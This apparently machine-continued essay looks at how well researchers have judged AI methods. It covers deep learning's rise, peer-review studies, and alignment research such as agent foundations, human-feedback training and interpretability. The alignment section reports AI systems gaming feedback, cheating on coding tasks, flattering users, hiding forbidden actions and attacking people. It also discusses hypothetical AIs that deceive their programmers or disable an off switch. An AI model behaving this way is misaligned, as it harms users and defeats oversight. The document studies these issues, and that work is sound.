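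IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that AlexNet had an error rate of 15% in 2012, against 26% for the runner-up. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. Li had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". AlexNet's design was close to LeCun's from the 1990s. The biggest difference was size, as AlexNet had 60 million adjustable connections and a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000.

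The reviewers and their colleagues then quickly accepted the clear result. Almost every entry in the next year's contest used neural networks.

### The reasons for doubt

A serious sceptic in 2005 could have given at least four technical reasons, and they have held up differently.

Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it might stop at a local optimum, a shallow valley far above the lowest point. Small networks do get stuck this way, but the problem turned out to matter much less in large ones. A flat point is a true valley only if the ground rises in every direction. If each direction were independent and equally likely to curve up or down, a flat point in a network with $n$ connections would be a valley with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten connections and practically zero for a million. Real directions are not independent, so this is only a rough guide,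 but LeCun, Bengio and Hinton report in their 2015 review of deep learning that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start.

**Fading error signals.** The standard artificial neuron of the 1990s had a slope of at most a quarter, so each layer shrank the error signal on its way back. After seven layers, ignoring the effect of the connection strengths, at most

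$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^7\approx 0.00006$$

of it was left. This was a real fault, and making the network bigger would not have cured it. AlexNet used a simpler neuron that passes the whole signal back whenever it is active.

A network with more connections than training examples can overfit, meaning that it memorises the examples and learns nothing general. AlexNet had 50 connections for every training image. Its builders found that it overfitted badly, and they reduced this by adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images and by randomly switching off half the units in some layers during training. Sceptics were wrong to conclude that a network that big could not generalise. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can memorise random labels, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real, so the number of connections alone does not determine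 whether a network will generalise.

Neural networks did get weak results on the usual data sets. Caltech 101 has about 90 pictures per category, and hand-designed features did better there because they contained knowledge that a network had too few examples to learn. The ImageNet contest had about 1,200 per category. Researchers already knew that data mattered. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt made a training set "as large as possible" their first recommendation, and they enlarged their own by distorting its images.

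Minsky also objected to how neural networks reason, not only to how they are trained. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990), he granted that early networks had needed far more computation and memory than anyone had in the 1960s. But he held that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient" at reasoning, partly because they had no adequate short-term memory. He was wrong that the deficiency was inherent, since neural networks have since proved theorems. He was right that the networks of 1990 needed a different architecture, and language models now get much of the short-term memory he thought was missing by looking back over their own text.

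Put together, I'd call the doubts reasonable in 2000 and hard to defend by 2011.

In 2000 nobody had the image data or cheap hardware that a network of AlexNet's size needed, so it would have failed. One reader of the Understanding AI article pointed out that the components worked only in combination. By 2011 neural networks had produced the speech results and won a contest for recognising traffic signs. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group had set a record on handwritten digits with an ordinary back-propagation network on a graphics card. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber takes that record as a sign that hardware had mattered more than new algorithms.

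Some people predicted the shift to deep learning. LeCun told a panel in 2008 that the vision systems of the day were too shallow, and that researchers would converge on designs with many stages and would "have to learn the features". Researchers did almost exactly that within five years. LeCun was less patient by 2010, when he told students that the machine learning community "oscillates between defeatism and denial".

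### An average verdict and a varied portfolio

A field can be wrong about a method on average and still get the benefit of it, as long as somebody pays for the work. Suppose that each of twenty funders has a 10% chance of liking an unpopular method enough to support it. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

If they keep the same opinions but pool their money and go by majority vote, the chance is less than one in a million. Real funders read the same reviews and talk to each other, so the true advantage of deciding separately is smaller, but still large.

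ARPA controlled most of the funding for American AI in the late 1960s, so choosing what to fund was closer to a single vote than to twenty separate decisions. The reverse was true in the 2000s. A Canadian institute paid for the research groups, people who played video games paid for the development of graphics chips, and Li stretched her own laboratory's budget to pay for the labels. Hardly any of them were spending the money to develop AGI. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the average reviewer judged research well, but good evidence that it helps to have more than one possible funder.

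Funding many approaches has a cost, which is easy to forget when looking at Hinton's success. Denicoff told Olazaran that research budgets seldom grow, so each exciting new field pushes an older one aside. He had also often heard researchers say they needed just one more year and one more million dollars, and most of them were presumably wrong. A funder who supports every stubborn minority will also pay for failures such as de Garis's robot kitten. The Canadian programme was a good bet partly because it was cheap, and it would have been a reasonable one even if neural networks had never worked.

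The minority also needed a way to convince people who disliked its methods. ImageNet provided one, because every team trained on the same images and received a score that didn't depend on reviewers' preferences. Builders of cognitive architectures also had funders, some for decades, but they never had a comparable test.

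## How well researchers predict research results in controlled studies

Controlled studies measure how often researchers agree with one another or turn out to be right when they judge many papers or ideas under the same conditions. These studies address smaller questions than how well reviewers judged papers in the 2000s. Nobody counted how many papers those reviewers judged well, or how many good papers on other methods they rejected alongside those on neural networks.

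### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS, which rejected Hinton's paper in 2007 when it was called NIPS, has twice had two committees review the same sample of papers. In the first test, in 2014, program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence randomly picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, and 166 papers went through the whole process twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of them, or 25.9%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. The chairs had guessed 25% and 20% beforehand, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%, so at least some people knew roughly how unreliable the reviews were.

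Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% expected from random choice. The rate falls to 16.0% if near misses on borderline papers count as agreement. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

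Agreement on 77% of papers sounds respectable, but most of it consists of papers that neither committee accepted. The committees agreed much less about which papers deserved a place, and the choosier the conference, the less they would have agreed:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would reject | Same share if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or special billing | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
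| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

One committee would have given talks or special billing to 29 papers and the other to 25. Only three papers were on both lists, and chance would have produced about one. Chairs also consider how broadly a paper will appeal, which may explain some of the difference. A funder looking for the next important method has to choose from the same top few percent, where these committees agreed least.

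*The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates peer review using reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference. For papers with three reviewers, the simulated disagreement rate is almost exactly the 2021 NeurIPS rate, so the problem is probably not limited to NeurIPS.

A paper that one committee accepts has about an even chance of being rejected by another, so one rejection in 2007 is weak evidence that reviewers were prejudiced against deep learning.

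### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion. They split each score into three parts,

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gives to paper $i$, $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, the shared part and the personal part were almost equal, with variances of 1.28 and 1.27. About half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

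Cortes and Lawrence looked up each paper's citations seven years later, because the reviewers' disagreement doesn't show who was right. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

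Part of that contrast is statistical, because the scores of accepted papers lie in a narrow range at the top, which weakens any correlation. If scores and citations both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the lower three-quarters of papers and 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is two standard errors below 0.15, so the reviewers probably were worse at judging the top papers, but by less than the raw difference in correlations.

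Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. Citations measure several things besides importance. A 2005 paper on support vector machines could have collected hundreds of citations without bringing anyone closer to AGI.

### What authors expected

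*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct measure of calibration. It surveyed people who had submitted papers to the same 2021 conference, asking how likely each of their papers was to be accepted and telling them that about 21% of submissions had been accepted in the previous four years. The median of 9,907 answers was 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

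Forecasts of up to 35% matched the results quite well. Above 35%, a higher forecast did not mean the predicted result was more likely. More than one answer in twenty was 100%.

Rastogi and colleagues scored the forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection) and averaging the results, so lower is better. The most senior authors, whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, scored 0.33. Those invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36, a difference that could be chance. Both groups would have done better by giving every paper a 50% chance, which would have scored 0.25, or a 25% chance, which would have scored about 0.19.

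Noisy reviewing limits how well anyone can predict which papers will be accepted, but it doesn't justify this overestimate, because an author who knows about the noise should lower their estimate from 70% towards 25%. Some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked, although the organisers had promised confidentiality. Nearly three-quarters of the possible answers are also missing.

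Authors did better at comparing their own papers. When the conference accepted one of two papers by the same author and rejected the other, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers agreed with each other about as often, 68% of the time. A researcher's ranking of their own projects can therefore be useful even when their probability estimates are far too high.

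These authors had the base rate and were forecasting an event four months away, whereas Pennachin and Goertzel had no base rate when they gave the integrative approach an "excellent chance" of reaching AGI.

### Picking the better of two ideas

An experiment can show which of two methods performs better, while a paper's acceptance reflects a committee's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language processing researchers to compare pairs of competing ideas from recent papers, such as two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules, and predict which had won on most of the benchmarks. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after seeing the answers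 raised this only to 60%.

The sample is small enough that a panel with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer right about one time in twelve. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each judgment, and Wen and colleagues had deliberately picked difficult pairs.

Individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, which looks like a shared view of what works. But each vote helps to make its own majority. Five people tossing coins split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and on average they match their own majority this often:

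$$\tfrac{2}{32}\times 1+\tfrac{10}{32}\times\tfrac{4}{5}+\tfrac{20}{32}\times\tfrac{3}{5}\approx 0.69.$$

So the experts agreed only slightly more than coins would have.

Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a full set of 1,585. They could not rule out that it relied on quirks in how papers describe ideas, but it also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. The descriptions apparently held some information that the experts did not use. Wen and colleagues found that the experts were often misled when the more mathematical idea was the worse one. Researchers may have made a similar mistake in the years when theorems helped make support vector machines popular.

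### Judging an idea before anyone has built it

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas for getting better answers from language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI had written 24. Each researcher chose some topics, was randomly assigned an idea from one of them, and spent about 100 hours building and testing it. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other reviewers had given the written ideas.

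Before testing, the AI's ideas averaged 6.0 out of 10 for effectiveness, compared with 4.8 for the human ones. After testing, the averages were 4.1 and 4.8. The final difference could be due to chance, but the average for the AI's ideas fell by far more than chance would explain.

The reviewers predicted the human ideas' average score almost exactly, but could hardly tell which of those ideas would work. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so those that seemed more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. With samples of only 19 and 24 ideas, the true correlations could still be moderate. A correlation close to 1 would be unrealistic, since even the average scores from two NeurIPS committees reading the same finished papers correlated at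 only 0.55 to 0.59.

The reviewers' written comments suggest why ideas were so hard to judge on paper. Reviewers often assumed a method would work and considered how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements, and methods that barely beat a much simpler prompt. They had also liked one AI-generated idea partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Six of the AI-generated ideas had a human study replaced in this way, but leaving those ideas out did not change the main result.

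AGI researchers in the 2000s mostly judged one another's designs at this early stage, before anyone had finished building the systems. A design in which every component helps every other one is exciting if it works, and readers had no results to prompt questions about costs or simpler alternatives.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested people who could learn from results as they went, as working researchers usually can. Its 24 experts, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked on eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. At least two experts tried each problem. An expert described an experiment in words, an AI programmer ran it, and the expert read the results and chose the next one, using up to 40 hours on a single processor. Everyone had the same AI programmer, so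 differences in score came mainly from the choice of experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn then gave the problems to AI models and compared how much computation each needed to match the score of the best expert attempt. That attempt used 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to match it (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, the model would take about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The experts could not use AI to help design experiments, so the comparison doesn't measure what people and models can do together.

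This benchmark scores real results rather than opinions. It doesn't measure how common good taste is among researchers, because Jaffe and Sherburn only used problems on which an expert could do far better than a naive solution. They also deliberately chose problems with quick feedback. A bad guess wastes only a few hours, so someone who predicts poorly but reads results well can still do well. The same person would score about as well as chance in Wen and colleagues' study. What people call good taste in experiments may therefore depend less on predicting results than on noticing quickly that an idea has failed.

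*TastyBench*, the LessWrong post on research taste, would class this as tactical taste, since the experts did not choose the problem. Strategic taste seems to be a separate skill, at least in AI models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

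### Agreement is not correctness

Research on the safety of future AI systems often produces no result to check a judgment against, or none for many years, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often researchers agreed with each other. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals that an AI had written. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, agreement was 68% for judgments in which they declared strong confidence, but only 49% across all judgments.

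To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen label for 77% of these. Because the pairs were selected for being clear, this figure is weak evidence of how well safety researchers judge proposals in general.

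In 23% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion.

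The best AI model agreed with 60% of the labels, and models that scored highest on other tests were close to chance. The models may be bad at judging safety research, or the labels may partly reflect the preferences of ten particular people, which a good judge need not share. This test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The difficulty is easy to see with a little algebra. If two judges are each right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

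$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

This equals 0.77 when $p$ is about 0.87 or about 0.13, so judges who are usually wrong can agree as often as judges who are usually right. If the judges all learned from the same teachers, their mistakes won't be independent, and their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, and so make identical but worthless decisions. A majority at AGI-09 favored integrative designs, but nobody could check at the time whether that majority was right.

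Judges who often disagree can still be accurate as a group. If independent judges were each right 62% of the time, two of them would agree about 53% of the time, which matches the initial agreement rate, and a majority of five would be right about 72% of the time. Wen and colleagues' results with panels of five suggest that real panels can't be relied on to improve this much.

Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since committees will make mistakes anyway, it is better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. The same reasoning favours having many separate funders.

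### When to trust an expert's judgment

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in their paper on famous AI predictions, used the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions under which experts tend to be reliable. Experts do well when the same kind of task repeats, when they soon find out whether they were right, and when they can break a problem into parts and analyse it objectively. Shanteau's reliable experts include chess masters and grain inspectors, and his unreliable ones include stockbrokers and parole officers. Armstrong and colleagues consider feedback, preferably immediate, especially important.

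Choosing the next experiment meets most of these conditions, and choosing an approach to AGI meets almost none. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether their hunches are right 60% of the time or only 50%. For a 60% record to stand two standard errors above an even one, they need about

$$\left(\frac{2\times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2=100$$

outcomes. At one experiment a week, that takes two years. At one bet on an approach to AGI every twenty years, it takes two thousand.

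Skill at the quick decisions doesn't necessarily carry over to the slow ones. Computer vision researchers in the 2000s had excellent short-term feedback, which correctly showed that hand-designed features beat neural networks on the data sets they had. The more closely they followed that feedback, the less reason they had to work on neural networks, which would win once the data sets grew.

Even with feedback, researchers don't always predict well. Many NeurIPS authors had submitted papers before and were still badly overconfident, perhaps because they could blame rejections on careless reviewers, sometimes with good reason. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study came from a field where experiments are fast, but researchers seldom publish failed ideas, so the experts had mostly read about ideas that worked.

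A twenty-year forecast can be easier in one respect than the predictions in these studies. Two similar methods may differ so little that hardly anyone could predict which will do better, while the price of computing had followed a steady trend for decades. Moravec and Legg could extrapolate that trend and check it every year, and that part of their forecasts held up best. They were worse at predicting which techniques would turn the computing power into intelligence, for which they had no comparable series of past results.

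## How judgments about alignment methods have fared, and what the AGI record adds

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment researchers often have to commit to a method years before anyone can tell whether it works, much as AGI researchers did. The field is young, but there is already evidence on some of its best-known judgments. These judgments come from the disputes that drew the most attention, so they are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes people made than to how often people made them.

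### MIRI and the mathematics of ideal agents

In 2013 MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, began to focus on what it called agent foundations. Its researchers thought that nobody could align a very capable AI without a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and keep its goals.

One of their problems was the off switch. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps working and 4 if someone switches it off. It gains by disabling the switch. If its designers raise the reward for being switched off to 12, it gains by pressing the switch itself. If they set both rewards to 10, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to keep the switch working. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues examined several fixes of this kind and found none satisfactory. Results like this helped rule out simple ideas, but nobody has turned them into a way of training a real system.

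From 2017, MIRI put most of its effort into a different programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research and called for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. That August, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski 2024) that the institute had closed its agent foundations team. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

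Soares was judging the 2017 programme. MIRI gave up on agent foundations mostly because it expected to run out of time. In late 2023 its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, and because of GPT-4 some of them had come to think that developers might need few new ideas to build it. These events are evidence against the judgment that the theory would be ready in time, but not about whether a finished theory would help.

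Few of the AGI projects of the 2000s ended with such a plain admission from their leaders. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the conclusion. She argued in a note to the update that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should hire more people to run experiments.

A reader of the update thought MIRI was giving up on theory too soon. By the reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader also argued that theoretical progress can be invisible from outside until it arrives, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein found that they didn't need it. The count is a fair reason not to call the problem hopeless. The Einstein argument is weaker, because supporters of any stalled theory, including Novamente's, could make it.

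### What early writers expected AI to understand

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building. The genie throws her out of the building, because the wish left out nearly everything you cared about. Ten years later, Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said this was "pretty realistic" compared with other fictional depictions of AI.

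GPT-4 does not behave like the broom. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, took this as a reason for MIRI to become more optimistic. He argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to obtain an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 usually answers sensibly when asked whether an outcome is good, so he thought it was well on the way to being such a function. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people, though many readers thought he had.

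Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said he had always distinguished between an AI's model of the world and its preferences. He thinks it is easy to get human values into the model but hard to get them into the preferences.

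Some arithmetic shows why the model might still matter. Say that a full description of human values takes a million bits. Nobody could write that out by hand, and a training process would never land on it by chance. But if a network already contains the concept, a designer only has to point to it, and picking one concept out of a million takes about

$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 20 \text{ bits}.$$

These numbers are invented, but the commenters argued over the same idea. One summarised Barnett's position as a short program that queries GPT about what is good. A critic answered that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody would call that progress on alignment. Others thought this was a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone knows nothing of the situation and thinks far more slowly than the AI. A language model's knowledge of values,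 they said, is in the same network that chooses what to do. They seem right that this is a better starting point, but the 20 bits must still specify the right concept and continue to do so as the system becomes more capable.

MIRI was clearly wrong about the order in which AI capabilities would arrive. In 2010 someone remarked that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Rob Bensinger, who defended MIRI in this dispute, has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would get this good at language so early. The order matters because researchers can now use a system's understanding of people while the system is still weak enough to correct.

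Yudkowsky considers the central role of language models a small reason for hope, but he calls deep learning's opacity a huge reason for pessimism. His main claim, about getting a system far smarter than people to care about the right things, remains untested.

A year later Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly, and restated his point. He said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had expected a general AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas current models mostly do what their users mean. The latter is a fair description of how current models handle instructions. Another reviewer thought that the whole community had changed its mind since 2007 and that some people had forgotten doing so. The participants still disagreed about what people had predicted, even with sixteen years of essays and talks to consult.

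### Training on human feedback

Developers make most language models helpful partly by training them on people's judgments. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choice. If it gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, its predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly.

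In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In another experiment, they tried to teach a robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

Sceptics expected this second kind of result to get worse with more capable systems. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described an imaginary AI built to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy, and when it suggests injecting them with heroin, its programmers forbid it. Later it becomes clever enough to see that they would change its goals if they knew its plans, so it behaves reassuringly and waits. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that rewarding a very capable system for high ratings on many tasks would teach it to do whatever gets high ratings, including deceiving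 the raters.

Human feedback has worked very well as a way of making useful assistants. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody found a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong, and fixed it in the next version. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in this view, but they describe the trend correctly.

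The failures that sceptics described have also appeared. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same year, often cheated on coding tasks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude and other systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

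In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Many sceptics would now say much the same. The position is consistent, but good behaviour by today's models is hardly evidence against it, so people who hold it ought to say which results in the next few models would change their minds.

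Researchers can already measure how far alignment training carries over to new situations, and two reports from Anthropic in 2026 differ on how well it does. In May, Kutasov and colleagues described experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

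The reports conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found a case of poor generalisation. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results on separate audits did not. Whether the same basic method worked depended on the training data. Neither result can confirm or refute a 2017 prediction that "training on human judgments" would work, or that it would not, because such a prediction is too general.

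### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a network. If they could read a model's reasoning directly, they might catch a bad motive that its behaviour didn't reveal. Many of them believed in superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this. It rewrites the activity $x$ in one part of a model as a mixture of directions $d_i$, called features, from a very long list, using as few as it can. Training minimises

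$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i ,\qquad f_i\ge 0.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote.

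In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders at about the same time. In March 2025 it reported that it had used them to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity did better, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. That December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to check its progress. Anthropic's team made a similar move within about a year. Lindsey attributes that move to the growing need to investigate and monitor misbehaving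 models, and does not say that the older agenda failed.

Some researchers also doubted whether the features meant what they seemed to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that "responded" to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random connection strengths, which have learned nothing. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence, and a method should have to do clearly better on a trained network than on a random one.

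Defenders of sparse autoencoders answer that detecting harmful requests was the wrong job for them. Researchers who already know which concept they want can train a classifier for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder may find concepts that nobody thought to look for. This argument is reasonable, but it claims less than the original hope of understanding a whole model. DeepMind's negative results came only about a year and a half after Anthropic's first widely read ones, while Cyc's builders worked for much longer without a comparable test.

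### Are single neurons unreadable?

The case for sparse autoencoders rested on an earlier judgment that the neuron, though the most natural unit of computation in a network, is not "a natural unit for human understanding" (Anthropic, 2023). The reason was that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

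In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. He had helped create the belief he was attacking. In 2019 he and a colleague found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread out over a set of dog neurons, and they took it as a case of a network hiding one concept among others. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, that he never saw another such circuit, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. In his view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and grew to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

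Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", since the software is called John the Ripper.

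Published estimates of how readable neurons are have varied widely. The earliest pair of estimates in the table comes from Anthropic's test of a redesigned network, as summarised in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

| Who | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary network | Neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation | 35% |
| Anthropic, redesigned network | The same | 60% |
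| Anthropic, 2023 | Median neuron's score on a scale from 0 to 14 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons that were readable by its most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The rows measure different things in different networks, so they don't form a trend. They do show that the low scores of 2023 were weak evidence. Anthropic's zero came from a small single-layer network, and OpenAI's 1.7% depended on how well the automated tools of the time could describe a neuron. Contrary evidence had also appeared before the viral essay. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers could trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as sparse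 autoencoder features.

The new view has its own critics. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, who like Cammarata work for the interpretability company Goodfire, kept only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons in one model and found that its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. A group calling itself inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family the total grew 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the necessary share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so the number needed for each word or piece of a word grew by a factor of

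$$36\times\frac{21.5}{37.9}\approx 20,$$

from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear job, nobody can read 286,000 of them for every word. AI agents might, and Goodfire already uses agents to write its descriptions.

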